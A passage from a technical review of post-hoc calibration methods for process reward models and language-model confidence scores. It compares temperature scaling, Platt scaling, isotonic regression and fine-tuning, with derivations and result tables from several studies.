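The proof then allows a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. Raising the temperature moves a wrong, confident prediction toward 1/k for each of the k classes. The right answer is one half for each of two classes and zero for the rest, so no temperature gets there. The remaining error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the extra cross-entropy compared with the true probabilities), is at least of order

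$$\left(1-\alpha-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)\log k ,$$

where α runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Always predicting 1/k also has an error of order log k. With many overlapping classes, even the ideal temperature is therefore asymptotically no better than a random guess.

This theorem does not apply directly to PRMs because they have only two classes, so a prediction of 1/k is 0.5, which is exactly right in the overlap. But the reason for the failure still applies: a higher temperature pulls every prediction toward the uniform one, whatever the right answer is.

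Chidambaram and Ge also ran an experiment with two classes, drawn from overlapping 300-dimensional normal distributions. At the greatest overlap, the cross-entropy on test data was 4.30 after temperature scaling. It was 0.82 with Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, and 0.74 with a version that blends five examples at a time. But always predicting 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, and a high enough temperature gets arbitrarily close to that, which would have beaten every Mixup variant at this overlap. The fitted temperature must have been far from the best one, so the experiment is weak evidence about the limits of temperature scaling itself.

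### Different prefixes with the same score

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning have no fixed point at 0.5. In the one-score example, each turns 0.9 into 0.3, the average success probability. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, but no prefix has a success probability of 0.3. The promising prefixes score 0.6 too low and the others 0.2 too high.

A short derivation shows why no function of the score can do better. Let g(s) be any corrected score and p the true success probability. Adding and subtracting c(s) gives

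$$g(s) - p = \bigl(g(s) - c(s)\bigr) + \bigl(c(s) - p\bigr).$$

Now square both sides and average over the prefixes with the same score s. The first bracket is the same for all of them. The second averages to zero, because c(s) is their average success probability. The cross term therefore vanishes, and averaging over all scores gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(s)-p)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(s)-c(s))^2\bigr]}_{\text{correctable}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s)\bigr]}_{\text{within-score variation}} .$$

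Only the first term contains g. The second is the variance of the true success probability among prefixes with the same score, and remapping the scores does not change it.

| Correction | 0.9 becomes | Correctable error | Within-score variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Temperature scaling, T → ∞ | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Platt, isotonic or binning | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
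| Separate scores for the two groups | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When measured against single right-or-wrong outcomes, every total is higher by the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the same three-part split for all proper losses, including cross-entropy. They call the middle part the grouping term, also known as grouping loss.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reports 0.8 confidence in every answer. The model is correct 80% of the time, and every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, but anyone who reads the answers could predict which ones are wrong.

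According to the split above, how well standard calibration works on PRMs depends on how much the success probability varies among prefixes with the same score. Park and colleagues explain the poor results less exactly, saying that these methods work only if every prediction is too high or every prediction is too low. Isotonic regression can raise some scores and lower others, so it can correct errors in both directions if they occur at different scores. In the example, all the errors are in one direction, since no score is ever too low, but the best correction still leaves an error of 0.12.

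Some methods add a further error. Where the success rate falls as the score rises, isotonic regression pools the scores, which adds a loss that Dey and colleagues call the pooling gap. In the earlier example with four equal groups, pooling the success rates 0.5 and 0.3 at 0.4 adds 0.005 to the squared error. Histogram binning can follow a falling success rate, but it merges all the scores within a bin, so any differences between their success rates add to the within-score variation.

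### Measuring within-score variation

Within-score variation is hard to measure because it depends on true probabilities that nobody observes. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound. The method sorts cases into bins by score, then uses a decision tree to divide each bin into regions based on the network's internal representation of the input. It then compares the regions' success rates on separate data. If the rates within a bin differ by more than sampling noise and the bin's spread of scores can explain, the bin contains cases with different true probabilities.

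They applied this to 15 vision models trained on ImageNet photographs. On a test set of 30,000 paintings, toys, origami figures and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most models had substantial within-score variation. Isotonic regression calibrated the scores but did not reduce this variation. One recalibrated model, ConvNeXt Tiny, was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no within-score variation.

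A text classifier showed the same pattern. There was variation on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but no evidence of variation on the five topics it was trained on. The method gives only a lower bound, so it cannot rule out variation on familiar data. Still, the pattern suggests that PRMs may have this problem when they score questions harder than those in their training data.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the study of grouping loss to generative language models. Results from Dey and colleagues give a rough idea of its size in these models. For four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a predictor of correctness on the model's internal activations, then fitted the closest order-preserving function of the model's ordinary confidence score. On 3,270 yes/no questions, the full predictor's Brier score was 0.012 to 0.017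 lower than the function's, a much smaller difference than the 0.12 in the invented example. On harder science questions, the difference was clear for only one of the four models. However, these results are for confidence scores on finished short answers, and the predictor may miss part of the variation.

### A different mix of questions

A correction that is right for one set of questions can be wrong for another. The correction from 0.9 to 0.3 was fitted on the original mix, where a quarter of the prefixes are promising, so it can be wrong for a mix with different proportions of the same two groups.

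| Share of promising prefixes | Average success probability | Error of the raw score, 0.9 | Error of the old correction, 0.3 | Error of the best constant for this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

If more than 62.5% of the prefixes are promising, the old correction is worse than no correction at all.

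The cause is again that prefixes with the same score have different success probabilities. The correct map, c(s), is the average success probability at each score, and a new mix changes this average only if those probabilities differ. If every prefix scored 0.9 had the same success probability, the correction at that score would hold for any mix, at least with the same generator.

Dey and colleagues tested how well such maps transfer. They fitted isotonic regression to the confidence scores of two 3-billion-parameter models on 500 labelled questions, then changed the difficulty, task or subject. They also fitted a new map to 500 unlabelled questions of the new kind, using a separate correctness model's predictions in place of labels. Across all six settings, the new map's squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than the original map's. The total error includes outcome noise and within-score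 variation, so the correctable part must have fallen by a larger percentage.

The results were less uniform when a learned confidence score was applied to harder problems from MATH. Refitting the isotonic map lowered the squared error by 0.0055 for Llama but raised it by 0.0008 for Qwen. An outdated map can therefore add error, and measuring how much requires labelled examples of the new questions.

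### A different generator

Because an ordinary PRM does not take the generator as input, two generators that continue from the same prefix get the same score s. If their success probabilities are p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> and both are used equally often, the mean squared error for that prefix is

$$\tfrac12 (s-p_A)^2 + \tfrac12 (s-p_B)^2 = \left(s - \frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}\right)^2 .$$

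The last term does not contain s, so neither better training nor a better correction can remove it unless the input includes the generator. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B have average success rates of 23% and 80% on MATH500, so half the difference between them averages 0.285 across questions. Because the mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean, any score based on the question alone and used for both generators has a mean squared error of at least 0.285², or 0.081. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected PRM accordingly led to the same average sampling budget for all six generators.

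One remedy is to fit a separate correction for each generator. Suppose that in the one-score example the promising quarter comes from a strong generator and the rest from a weak one. Separate Platt corrections remove the whole error by keeping the strong generator's score at 0.9 and lowering the weak one's to 0.1. With separate temperatures, T = 1 is correct for the strong generator, but no temperature can lower the weak one's score below 0.5, so its error is at least 0.16 and the overall error is at least 0.12.

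A weaker generator tends to lower success probabilities overall, while a temperature only moves predicted probabilities toward or away from 0.5. If switching generators divided the odds of success by 9 for every prefix, a true success probability of 0.9 would become 0.5, and 0.5 would become 0.1. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −log 9 makes exactly this correction. Temperature scaling can't, because it leaves every prediction of 0.5 unchanged.

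Real generators differ in less regular ways. One may be weak at geometry and another at long calculations, so two prefixes with the same score can be equally likely to lead to a correct answer under one generator and have very different chances under the other. A separate calibration map for each generator corrects the average success rate at each score, but prefixes with the same score still differ in their chances of success.

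Qiao and colleagues express the problem as a sum. Let r be the PRM's score for a prefix, π₁ the generator that produced the rollouts for its training labels, and π₂ the generator now in use, with success probabilities q<sup>π₁</sup> and q<sup>π₂</sup>. Then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \underbrace{\left(r - q^{\pi_1}\right)}_{\text{PRM error}} + \underbrace{\left(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}\right)}_{\text{generator mismatch}} .$$

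If a PRM scores a prefix at 0.9, and the training generator succeeds from that prefix 85% of the time but the current generator only 30%, the total error is 0.60, of which 0.05 is PRM error and 0.55 is generator mismatch. A PRM can therefore predict the training generator's success rate perfectly and still be badly wrong for the generator in use. The mismatch is positive when the current generator is weaker than the training generator and negative when it is stronger, so the two errors can cancel.

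To isolate PRM error, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on a visual reasoning dataset, leaving out one set of geometry problems, and tested it on labels from the same generator. On held-out problems of the kinds it was trained on, the errors centred on zero but varied from prefix to prefix, partly because of noise in the rollout estimates. Lowering all the scores would not have reduced these errors. The errors were much larger on the omitted geometry problems.

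They then ran 16 continuations per prefix with a weaker generator, InternVL2.5-2B. The scores were now too high on average on familiar problems, and more so on the unfamiliar benchmark MathVision. Mismatch probably explains the gap on familiar problems, because the errors there had centred on zero with the original generator. The larger gap on MathVision could come from either term, because the PRM is also less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Separating the two terms would require rollouts from both generators on the same MathVision prefixes.

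## Where temperature and Platt scaling do work

Temperature scaling works well on ordinary classifiers because a single temperature can correct most of their calibration errors. Correcting those errors rarely requires moving a probability away from 0.5 or across it, which temperature scaling cannot do.

### Image and text classifiers

Guo and colleagues calibrated 19 neural networks, 15 for images and 4 for text. They compared the probability of each network's predicted class with how often the prediction was right, using ECE with 15 bins. Six of the results show the range:

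| Dataset and network | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 2.66% |
| ImageNet photographs, DenseNet 161 | 6.28% | 1.99% | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet 110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.58% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.93% |
| 20 News articles | 8.02% | 4.11% | 3.60% |
| Reuters articles | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.75% |

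Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of every network except the one for Reuters articles, which was already well calibrated. Of the six methods compared, it had the lowest ECE on ten of the image networks but on none of the text networks.

One number was enough because the errors were mostly in scale. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident, much as a Bradley–Terry model can by scaling up all its rewards. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, and the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters when there are 100 classes, was fitted on only 5,000 validation images and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100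 to 25.49%.

Temperature scaling could also lower these networks' confidence far enough to match their accuracy. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a high temperature can lower the top class's probability almost to 0.01. The film reviews have only two classes, so the top class's probability can't fall below 0.5, but that is low enough because the classifier is right more than half the time.

### CalArena's comparison of methods

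Guo and colleagues ranked methods by ECE on a small number of networks. For the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues collected predictions from 1,791 model-dataset pairs, most of them tabular. CalArena measures how much each method lowers the Brier score on test data. The table gives the average reduction, multiplied by 100.

| Collection | Pairs | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Best method |
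|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, older models, two classes | 832 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Tabular, newer models, two classes | 314 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Tabular, older models, more classes | 520 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Tabular, newer models, more classes | 84 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 4.09 | 4.52 | 5.17 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

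Most of the tabular models needed little correction. In both two-class tabular collections, the 95% intervals for the gains from temperature and Platt scaling include zero. Gains were much larger on most of the image tasks, where temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement that the best method did.

The two-class rows are the most relevant to PRMs, which also have two classes, "good" and "bad". Platt scaling had a larger average gain than temperature scaling in all three, although the intervals overlap widely. Berta and colleagues also ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others. Averaged over the three two-class collections, the top methods were Platt scaling and two closely related three-parameter methods, all of which include an offset that temperature scaling lacks. On ImageNet, temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling, probably because Platt scaling fits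 a separate correction for each of the 1,000 classes.

The gain from Platt scaling also depends on whether the formula is applied to the logit or the probability. Some software, including the widely used scikit-learn package, applies it to the probability. On the two-class image tasks, using the probability instead of the logit reduced the gain from 3.39 to 1.08.

The choice of metric explains part of the difference from the 2017 results. On image tasks with more than two classes, excluding ImageNet, temperature scaling ranked fourth by improvement in ECE but eighth by improvement in Brier score. On the older two-class tabular models, histogram binning with equal numbers of examples per bin improved ECE more than any other method but made the Brier score worse.

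### Probabilities that language models state

Language models, which CalArena does not cover, can state a probability when asked. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested these stated probabilities on biological hypotheses, such as whether a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a held-out experiment. The test set has 2,000 cases from each of three areas: drug effects on cells, gene-editing screens and genetic association studies. By design, half the hypotheses in each area are true.

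Without further training, the models ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their stated probabilities were generally too low. All four had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. The researchers then applied Platt scaling separately in each area. They fitted it on half of the cases, applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a stated probability and a smoothed estimate of how often such hypotheses were true.

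| Model | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering at once | 0.310 → 0.060 | 0.334 → 0.232 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 0.270 → 0.028 | 0.297 → 0.215 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
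| Ibis0 classifier | 0.066 → 0.021 | 0.177 → 0.171 | 0.820 → 0.819 |

Calibration error fell by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 for the four untrained models. The AUC, which measures ranking, changed by at most 0.003. It changed only because the two halves received slightly different corrections.

This is a success for Platt scaling in particular. Igoe and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, but it would probably have done much worse, because the stated probabilities were too low rather than too extreme. Telling the models to start from a probability of 0.5 improved calibration only modestly and made the ranking worse.

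The last row shows how much error remains after rescaling. The Ibis0 classifier is a version of Qwen3-30B that the researchers trained with cross-entropy on 96,000 cases of the same kind. After Platt scaling, GPT-5.6-sol was about as well calibrated as Ibis0, but its Brier score was still 0.035 higher. Ibis0 is better at telling true hypotheses from false ones, and rescaling GPT-5.6-sol's answers can't improve its ability to do that.

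Igoe and colleagues describe their recalibration as an upper bound on what a post-hoc fix can achieve and "not a deployable method", because it needs labelled outcomes from the same area. This requirement is a serious obstacle for a new type of experiment, but a smaller one for school or competition mathematics, where a program can easily produce calibration labels by checking final answers against a key.

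### Why selective prediction stays the same

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ and otherwise passes the question to a person. Lowering τ makes the system answer more questions, usually with a higher error rate. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on answered questions (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

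Temperature scaling cannot change this curve when it rescales a single confidence value s = σ(z), because it keeps the cases in the same order:

$$s \ge \tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sigma(z/T) \ge \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

With T = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.9 on the original confidence accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.75 on the scaled one. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change which combinations of risk and coverage are available. The same holds for Platt scaling with a positive slope.

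In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer general-knowledge questions, tested it on medical exam questions, and looked for a confidence threshold at which 75% of the accepted answers would be right. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the model was confident whether it was right or wrong. Even at the highest threshold, 1.0, only 66.6% of its accepted answers on the validation set were right. Temperature scaling narrowed its confidence to between 0.38 and 0.62, but the best accuracy was still 66.6%.

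Temperature scaling made the confidence scores in Luo and colleagues' experiment much better calibrated. Answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right two times in three, and scaling lowered their confidence to 0.62, which is close to that rate. Luo and colleagues conclude that scaling did nothing for selective prediction, but that is true only of the curve. Someone who had set the threshold at 0.75 without checking it on labelled data would have accepted those answers before scaling and none of them afterwards. Since this model could not reach 75% accuracy at any threshold, accepting nothing was the right decision.

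Improving the curve took a different kind of training. Two other versions of the model reached the target on the validation set:

| Training reward | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Share of test questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and calibration | 81.0% | 72.2% | 1.4% |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 78.9% | 78.9% | 3.0% |

The second version looks clearly better on the test set, but the two accuracies come from only about 18 and 38 answered questions. The larger tests on general-knowledge questions are more convincing. The calibration reward gave the lower ECE (0.05 against 0.24), while the ranking reward gave the lower area under the risk–coverage curve (0.44 against 0.51). Lower is better on both measures, so a model can be better calibrated but worse at selecting which questions to answer.

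Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, reach a similar result with multiple-choice questions. They applied temperature scaling to every model so that differences in overall confidence could not determine the result. Models trained with a Brier-score objective could still answer 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the questions at a 20% error rate than models trained on correctness alone.

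With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how a model ranks questions by confidence. Suppose a model gives three options the probabilities 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 on one question, and 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0 on another. It is more confident about the first. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.49 and 0.55, so it is now more confident about the second. Gao and colleagues say that temperature scaling "cannot repair a binary confidence ranking and need not repair a multiclass one". A PRM with two outputs is the binary case, so temperature scaling cannot repair its confidence ranking.

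### Conditions for success

In all the successful cases, the calibration labels record the event that the corrected score is supposed to predict. Ordinary classifiers are also trained on that event. The language models that Igoe and colleagues tested had no training on the benchmark, but Platt scaling was fitted to new labels of whether each hypothesis was true. A score that initially means something else can therefore become a usable probability, provided that the labels record the right event and the correction is flexible enough to map the score to that event's probability.

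The calibration data also resembled the test data. Guo and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and Igoe and colleagues split the cases in each area at random. This matters because calibration error can vary by area. Before correction, Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.33 for drug effects and 0.31 for gene-editing screens but only 0.08 for genetic associations, so a correction fitted on either of the first two areas would probably overshoot on the third.

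The share of positive cases also has to match, because a correction fitted to one mix can be wrong for another. When Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. They note that calibration may have carried over better because every area had an even split of true and false hypotheses.

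Finally, the errors followed a simple pattern that the correction could fix. The image networks were too confident in their predicted classes, which a temperature above 1 corrects. The language models judging hypotheses stated probabilities that were too low, which requires an offset. A PRM whose scores are too high for a weak generator also needs an offset, but in the opposite direction. The success with image classifiers therefore supports trying Platt scaling on the PRM, but doesn't show that temperature alone would be enough.

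## Experiments that applied post-hoc calibration to process reward models

Two studies have compared temperature scaling with other corrections on process reward models (PRMs). Park and colleagues used text-only mathematics problems, and Qiao and colleagues used problems with images. In both studies, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning left much larger errors than methods that retrain part of the PRM. Neither study tried Platt scaling, the simplest correction with an offset.

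### How Park and colleagues set up their test

Park and colleagues tested three PRMs with about 7 billion parameters each. The main one was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (the Qwen PRM), whose developers kept only the step labels on which different labelling methods agreed. The others were the Math-Shepherd PRM, trained on step labels generated automatically from rollouts, and ReasonEval-7B, which also rates whether a step is redundant.

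The six solution generators were two Llama models, two Qwen models and two "R1" models trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each generator, the researchers built a calibration set from 500 questions in the MATH training set, with eight solutions per question and eight rollouts per prefix. The same generator produced the solutions and the rollouts, so the labels reflect that generator's success, which the corrected scores have to predict.

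Park and colleagues tested the methods on MATH500 and on 60 much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They trained every method only on MATH questions, so AIME tests whether a correction still works on unfamiliar problems. They compared the three simple methods mainly with their own, which fine-tunes the PRM to predict quantiles of the success probability, and used its median prediction.

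### How wrong the uncorrected scores were

Park and colleagues subtracted the estimated success probability from the PRM's score for every prefix and plotted a histogram of the differences. Most of the differences are positive, and some histograms have a peak near 1. A difference near 1 means that the PRM's score was close to 1 but few or none of the eight continuations succeeded.

The table shows the errors of the uncorrected Qwen PRM. Accuracy is the share of single sampled answers that were right.

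| Generator | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 ECE | MATH500 Brier | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.241 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.205 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.227 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.154 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.330 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.101 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.289 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.161 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.385 |
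| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.148 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.414 |

Park and colleagues write in the abstract of their NeurIPS paper that PRMs overestimate success particularly when smaller models complete the reasoning. The MATH500 columns fit this claim, but on AIME the ECE is lowest for the weakest generator and highest for the most accurate one.

The average score explains most of this. Nearly all the AIME errors are overestimates, so the average score is roughly the average success rate plus the ECE, or about 0.24 for prefixes written by Llama-3.2-1B and about 0.65 for those written by R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM correctly gives much of the weak model's work a low score. It scores the stronger model's work much higher, but that model also fails on most AIME problems.

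Average calibration error (ACE), which weights every score bin equally regardless of how many prefixes it holds, is higher for the weak generator, as expected. It is 0.49 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.37 for R1-Qwen-7B. So at similar scores, the weak generator's success rate tends to fall further below the score, but fewer of its prefixes get high scores.

The exact size of the raw error is uncertain. Ma and colleagues evaluated the same PRMs and generators on the data that Park and colleagues had released. For R1-Qwen-7B, they found an ECE of 0.19 on MATH and 0.77 on AIME, while Park and colleagues had reported 0.11 and 0.51. Ma and colleagues' MATH figures come from the calibration questions rather than MATH500, which may explain part of the MATH gap. Different bins can't explain the AIME gap, because the Brier score, which uses no bins, was also higher (0.72 instead of 0.41). In both analyses,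 the PRM is far too optimistic on AIME.

### Where simple corrections helped and where they failed

Park and colleagues report the results of the three simple methods only as plots of the Brier score. They write that weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B often benefited from a correction that lowered overall confidence. On AIME, the simple methods usually calibrated poorly. Fine-tuning did better than all three methods for each of the three PRMs.

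ReasonEval was a partial exception, because Park and colleagues found it fairly well calibrated before any correction. Ma and colleagues' re-evaluation supports this only for some generators. On MATH questions, ReasonEval's raw ECE was 0.10 for solutions from Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.17 for the Qwen PRM. For solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, ReasonEval's raw ECE was 0.48 and the Qwen PRM's was 0.44.

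ReasonEval was also bad at choosing answers. When it picked the best of 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single sampled answer. The Qwen PRM raised accuracy to 86.4% and, after fine-tuning, was also better calibrated than ReasonEval. A PRM's calibration before correction is therefore a poor guide to how useful its scores can become.

Park and colleagues attribute the failures to "uniformly shifting or rescaling" the scores, which they think works only when all the errors are in the same direction. This explanation fits temperature scaling but not isotonic regression or histogram binning, which can raise some scores and lower others.

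The paper's measurements also contradict this explanation. The positive Brier score counts only overestimates, so its share of the full Brier score measures how one-sided the errors are. With the Qwen PRM, overestimates account for 97% to 99% of the squared error on AIME, depending on the generator. On MATH500, the share is 92% for Llama-3.2-1B but only 71% for the two R1 models. If consistent overestimation were enough for the simple methods to work, they should have done best on AIME, but they failed there.

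### A correction learned on easier questions

The change from MATH to AIME explains the pattern better. Any correction fitted on MATH reflects the generator's success rates there, which are much too high for AIME.

A very crude correction shows how much this matters. Suppose we ignore the PRM and give every AIME prefix the same success probability, equal to the generator's accuracy on MATH500. If the average AIME prefix succeeds as often as a fresh attempt at the problem, this constant's Brier score is at least the squared difference between the generator's accuracies on MATH500 and AIME. Under the same assumption, the best constant for AIME is the AIME accuracy a, and its Brier score is at most a(1 − a).

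| Generator | Uncorrected PRM | Constant from MATH500, at least | Best constant for AIME, at most | Fine-tuned PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.194 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.227 | 0.193 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.330 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.289 | 0.505 | 0.081 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.385 | 0.354 | 0.072 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414 | 0.378 | 0.121 | 0.069 |

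The two columns for constants are approximate, since longer solutions contribute more prefixes and may succeed less often, but the differences are large. For Llama-3.2-1B, even the constant from MATH500 removes about three quarters of the error, because this generator is weak on both sets of questions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the constant from MATH500 raises the Brier score from 0.289 to at least 0.505. Isotonic regression and binning keep more information than a constant, but their success rates come from the same easy questions.

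Temperature scaling has a further problem on AIME. Before calibration, the ECE of 0.236 and Brier score of 0.194 for Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the PRM scores most prefixes near 0 and a minority near 1. Suppose 24% of prefixes score 0.9, the other 76% score 0.03, and none can lead to a correct answer. This hypothetical case has an ECE of 0.239 and a Brier score of 0.195, close to the measured values.

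Even a temperature fitted to the AIME results themselves would help only a little. The best value, about 2.4, lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.71 but raises a score of 0.03 to 0.19, and the Brier score falls only to 0.15. A Platt offset of −6 would bring both scores below 0.03, but nothing in the MATH calibration set, where this generator succeeds more than a fifth of the time, would justify such a large offset.

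### How much the fine-tuned PRM really learned

For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, fine-tuning lowered the PRM's Brier score from 0.194 to 0.003. A program that always predicts a success probability of 0 would do almost as well, because the average success rate is only about 0.004. Its squared error on each prefix is the square of the estimated success probability, which is never larger than the probability itself, so its Brier score would be at most about 0.004. Its ECE would equal the average success rate, and the fine-tuned PRM's ECE is 0.0041.

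For Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Llama-8B, the fine-tuned PRM appears to do somewhat worse than the best constant prediction. R1-Qwen-7B gives the best evidence that the PRM learned more than a low average, because the PRM's Brier score of 0.069 is well below 0.121, the upper bound on the best constant's score. R1-Qwen-7B solves some AIME problems, so the PRM has successes to distinguish from failures.

The fine-tuned PRM did, however, lower its predictions to about the right level on AIME. It was trained on the same MATH questions as the simple methods, with no data on AIME success rates, so the text of the problems and solutions must contain information about difficulty that the original score does not.

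On MATH500, where the test questions resemble the calibration questions, the gains were smaller for most generators. The Brier score fell from 0.241 to 0.069 for Llama-3.2-1B but only from 0.154 to 0.127 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. ECE fell for all six generators, to between 0.09 and 0.15, but ACE rose for the two most accurate generators, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B.

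An ECE of 0.09 to 0.15 isn't especially low for familiar kinds of questions. Isotonic regression matches average scores to average success rates by design, so it might well have had the lowest ECE on MATH500 despite a worse Brier score. The fine-tuned PRM is at a disadvantage on ECE because its median prediction can differ from the average. The published plots of the simple methods show only Brier scores, so we can't tell from them which method had the lowest ECE.

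### How much error comes from the rollouts

Noise from eight rollouts adds at most 0.031 to a Brier score, and at most a(1 − a)/8 for a set of prefixes with average success rate a.

Rollout noise can add at most 0.022 to the Brier score for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, so it could account for nearly a third of the fine-tuned PRM's remaining 0.069. The same generator almost never succeeds on AIME, so the limit there is only 0.0005, which is too small to explain raw errors of 0.19 to 0.41. Noise adds the same expected amount to every method's Brier score on the same test prefixes, so it doesn't favour one method over another.

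Noise in the calibration labels can matter more for the fine-tuned PRM. When a prefix has a true success probability of 0.05, the median label from eight rollouts is 0, so a model that predicts the median perfectly is slightly too pessimistic. This error barely changes the Brier score, but it matters when someone needs to distinguish a difficult problem from an impossible one. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats such labels as counts, such as 2 successes in 16 attempts, instead of treating 2/16 as the exact success probability.

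The small number of AIME problems limits precision more seriously. Prefixes from the same problem share its difficulty, so thousands of prefixes from 60 problems give much less precision than thousands of independent observations would.

### The comparison by Qiao and colleagues

Qiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four benchmarks of questions with images: MathVision, the vision-only part of MathVerse, MathVista and MMStar. They built the PRM on InternVL3-8B, which reads text and images, and trained it with cross-entropy on soft rollout labels, so the PRM's errors can't come from a ranking loss.

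The researchers trained the PRM on 80% of the VisualPRM400K-v1.1 dataset and kept the other 20% for calibration. InternVL3-8B generated 16 rollouts from each calibration prefix. For the test, InternVL3-8B wrote solutions to the benchmark questions, and the researchers sampled 1,000 prefixes per benchmark from those solutions. The model then generated 16 rollouts from each of these prefixes. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

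The table gives the Brier scores, averaged over three training runs. The quantile regression column shows results for the researchers' adaptation of Park and colleagues' method to images.

| Benchmark | Generator's accuracy | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 29.9% | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.163 |
| MathVerse, vision only | 45.1% | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.190 |
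| MathVista | 65.9% | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.134 |
| MMStar | 66.3% | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.180 |
| Average | 51.8% | 0.260 | 0.237 | 0.279 | 0.167 |

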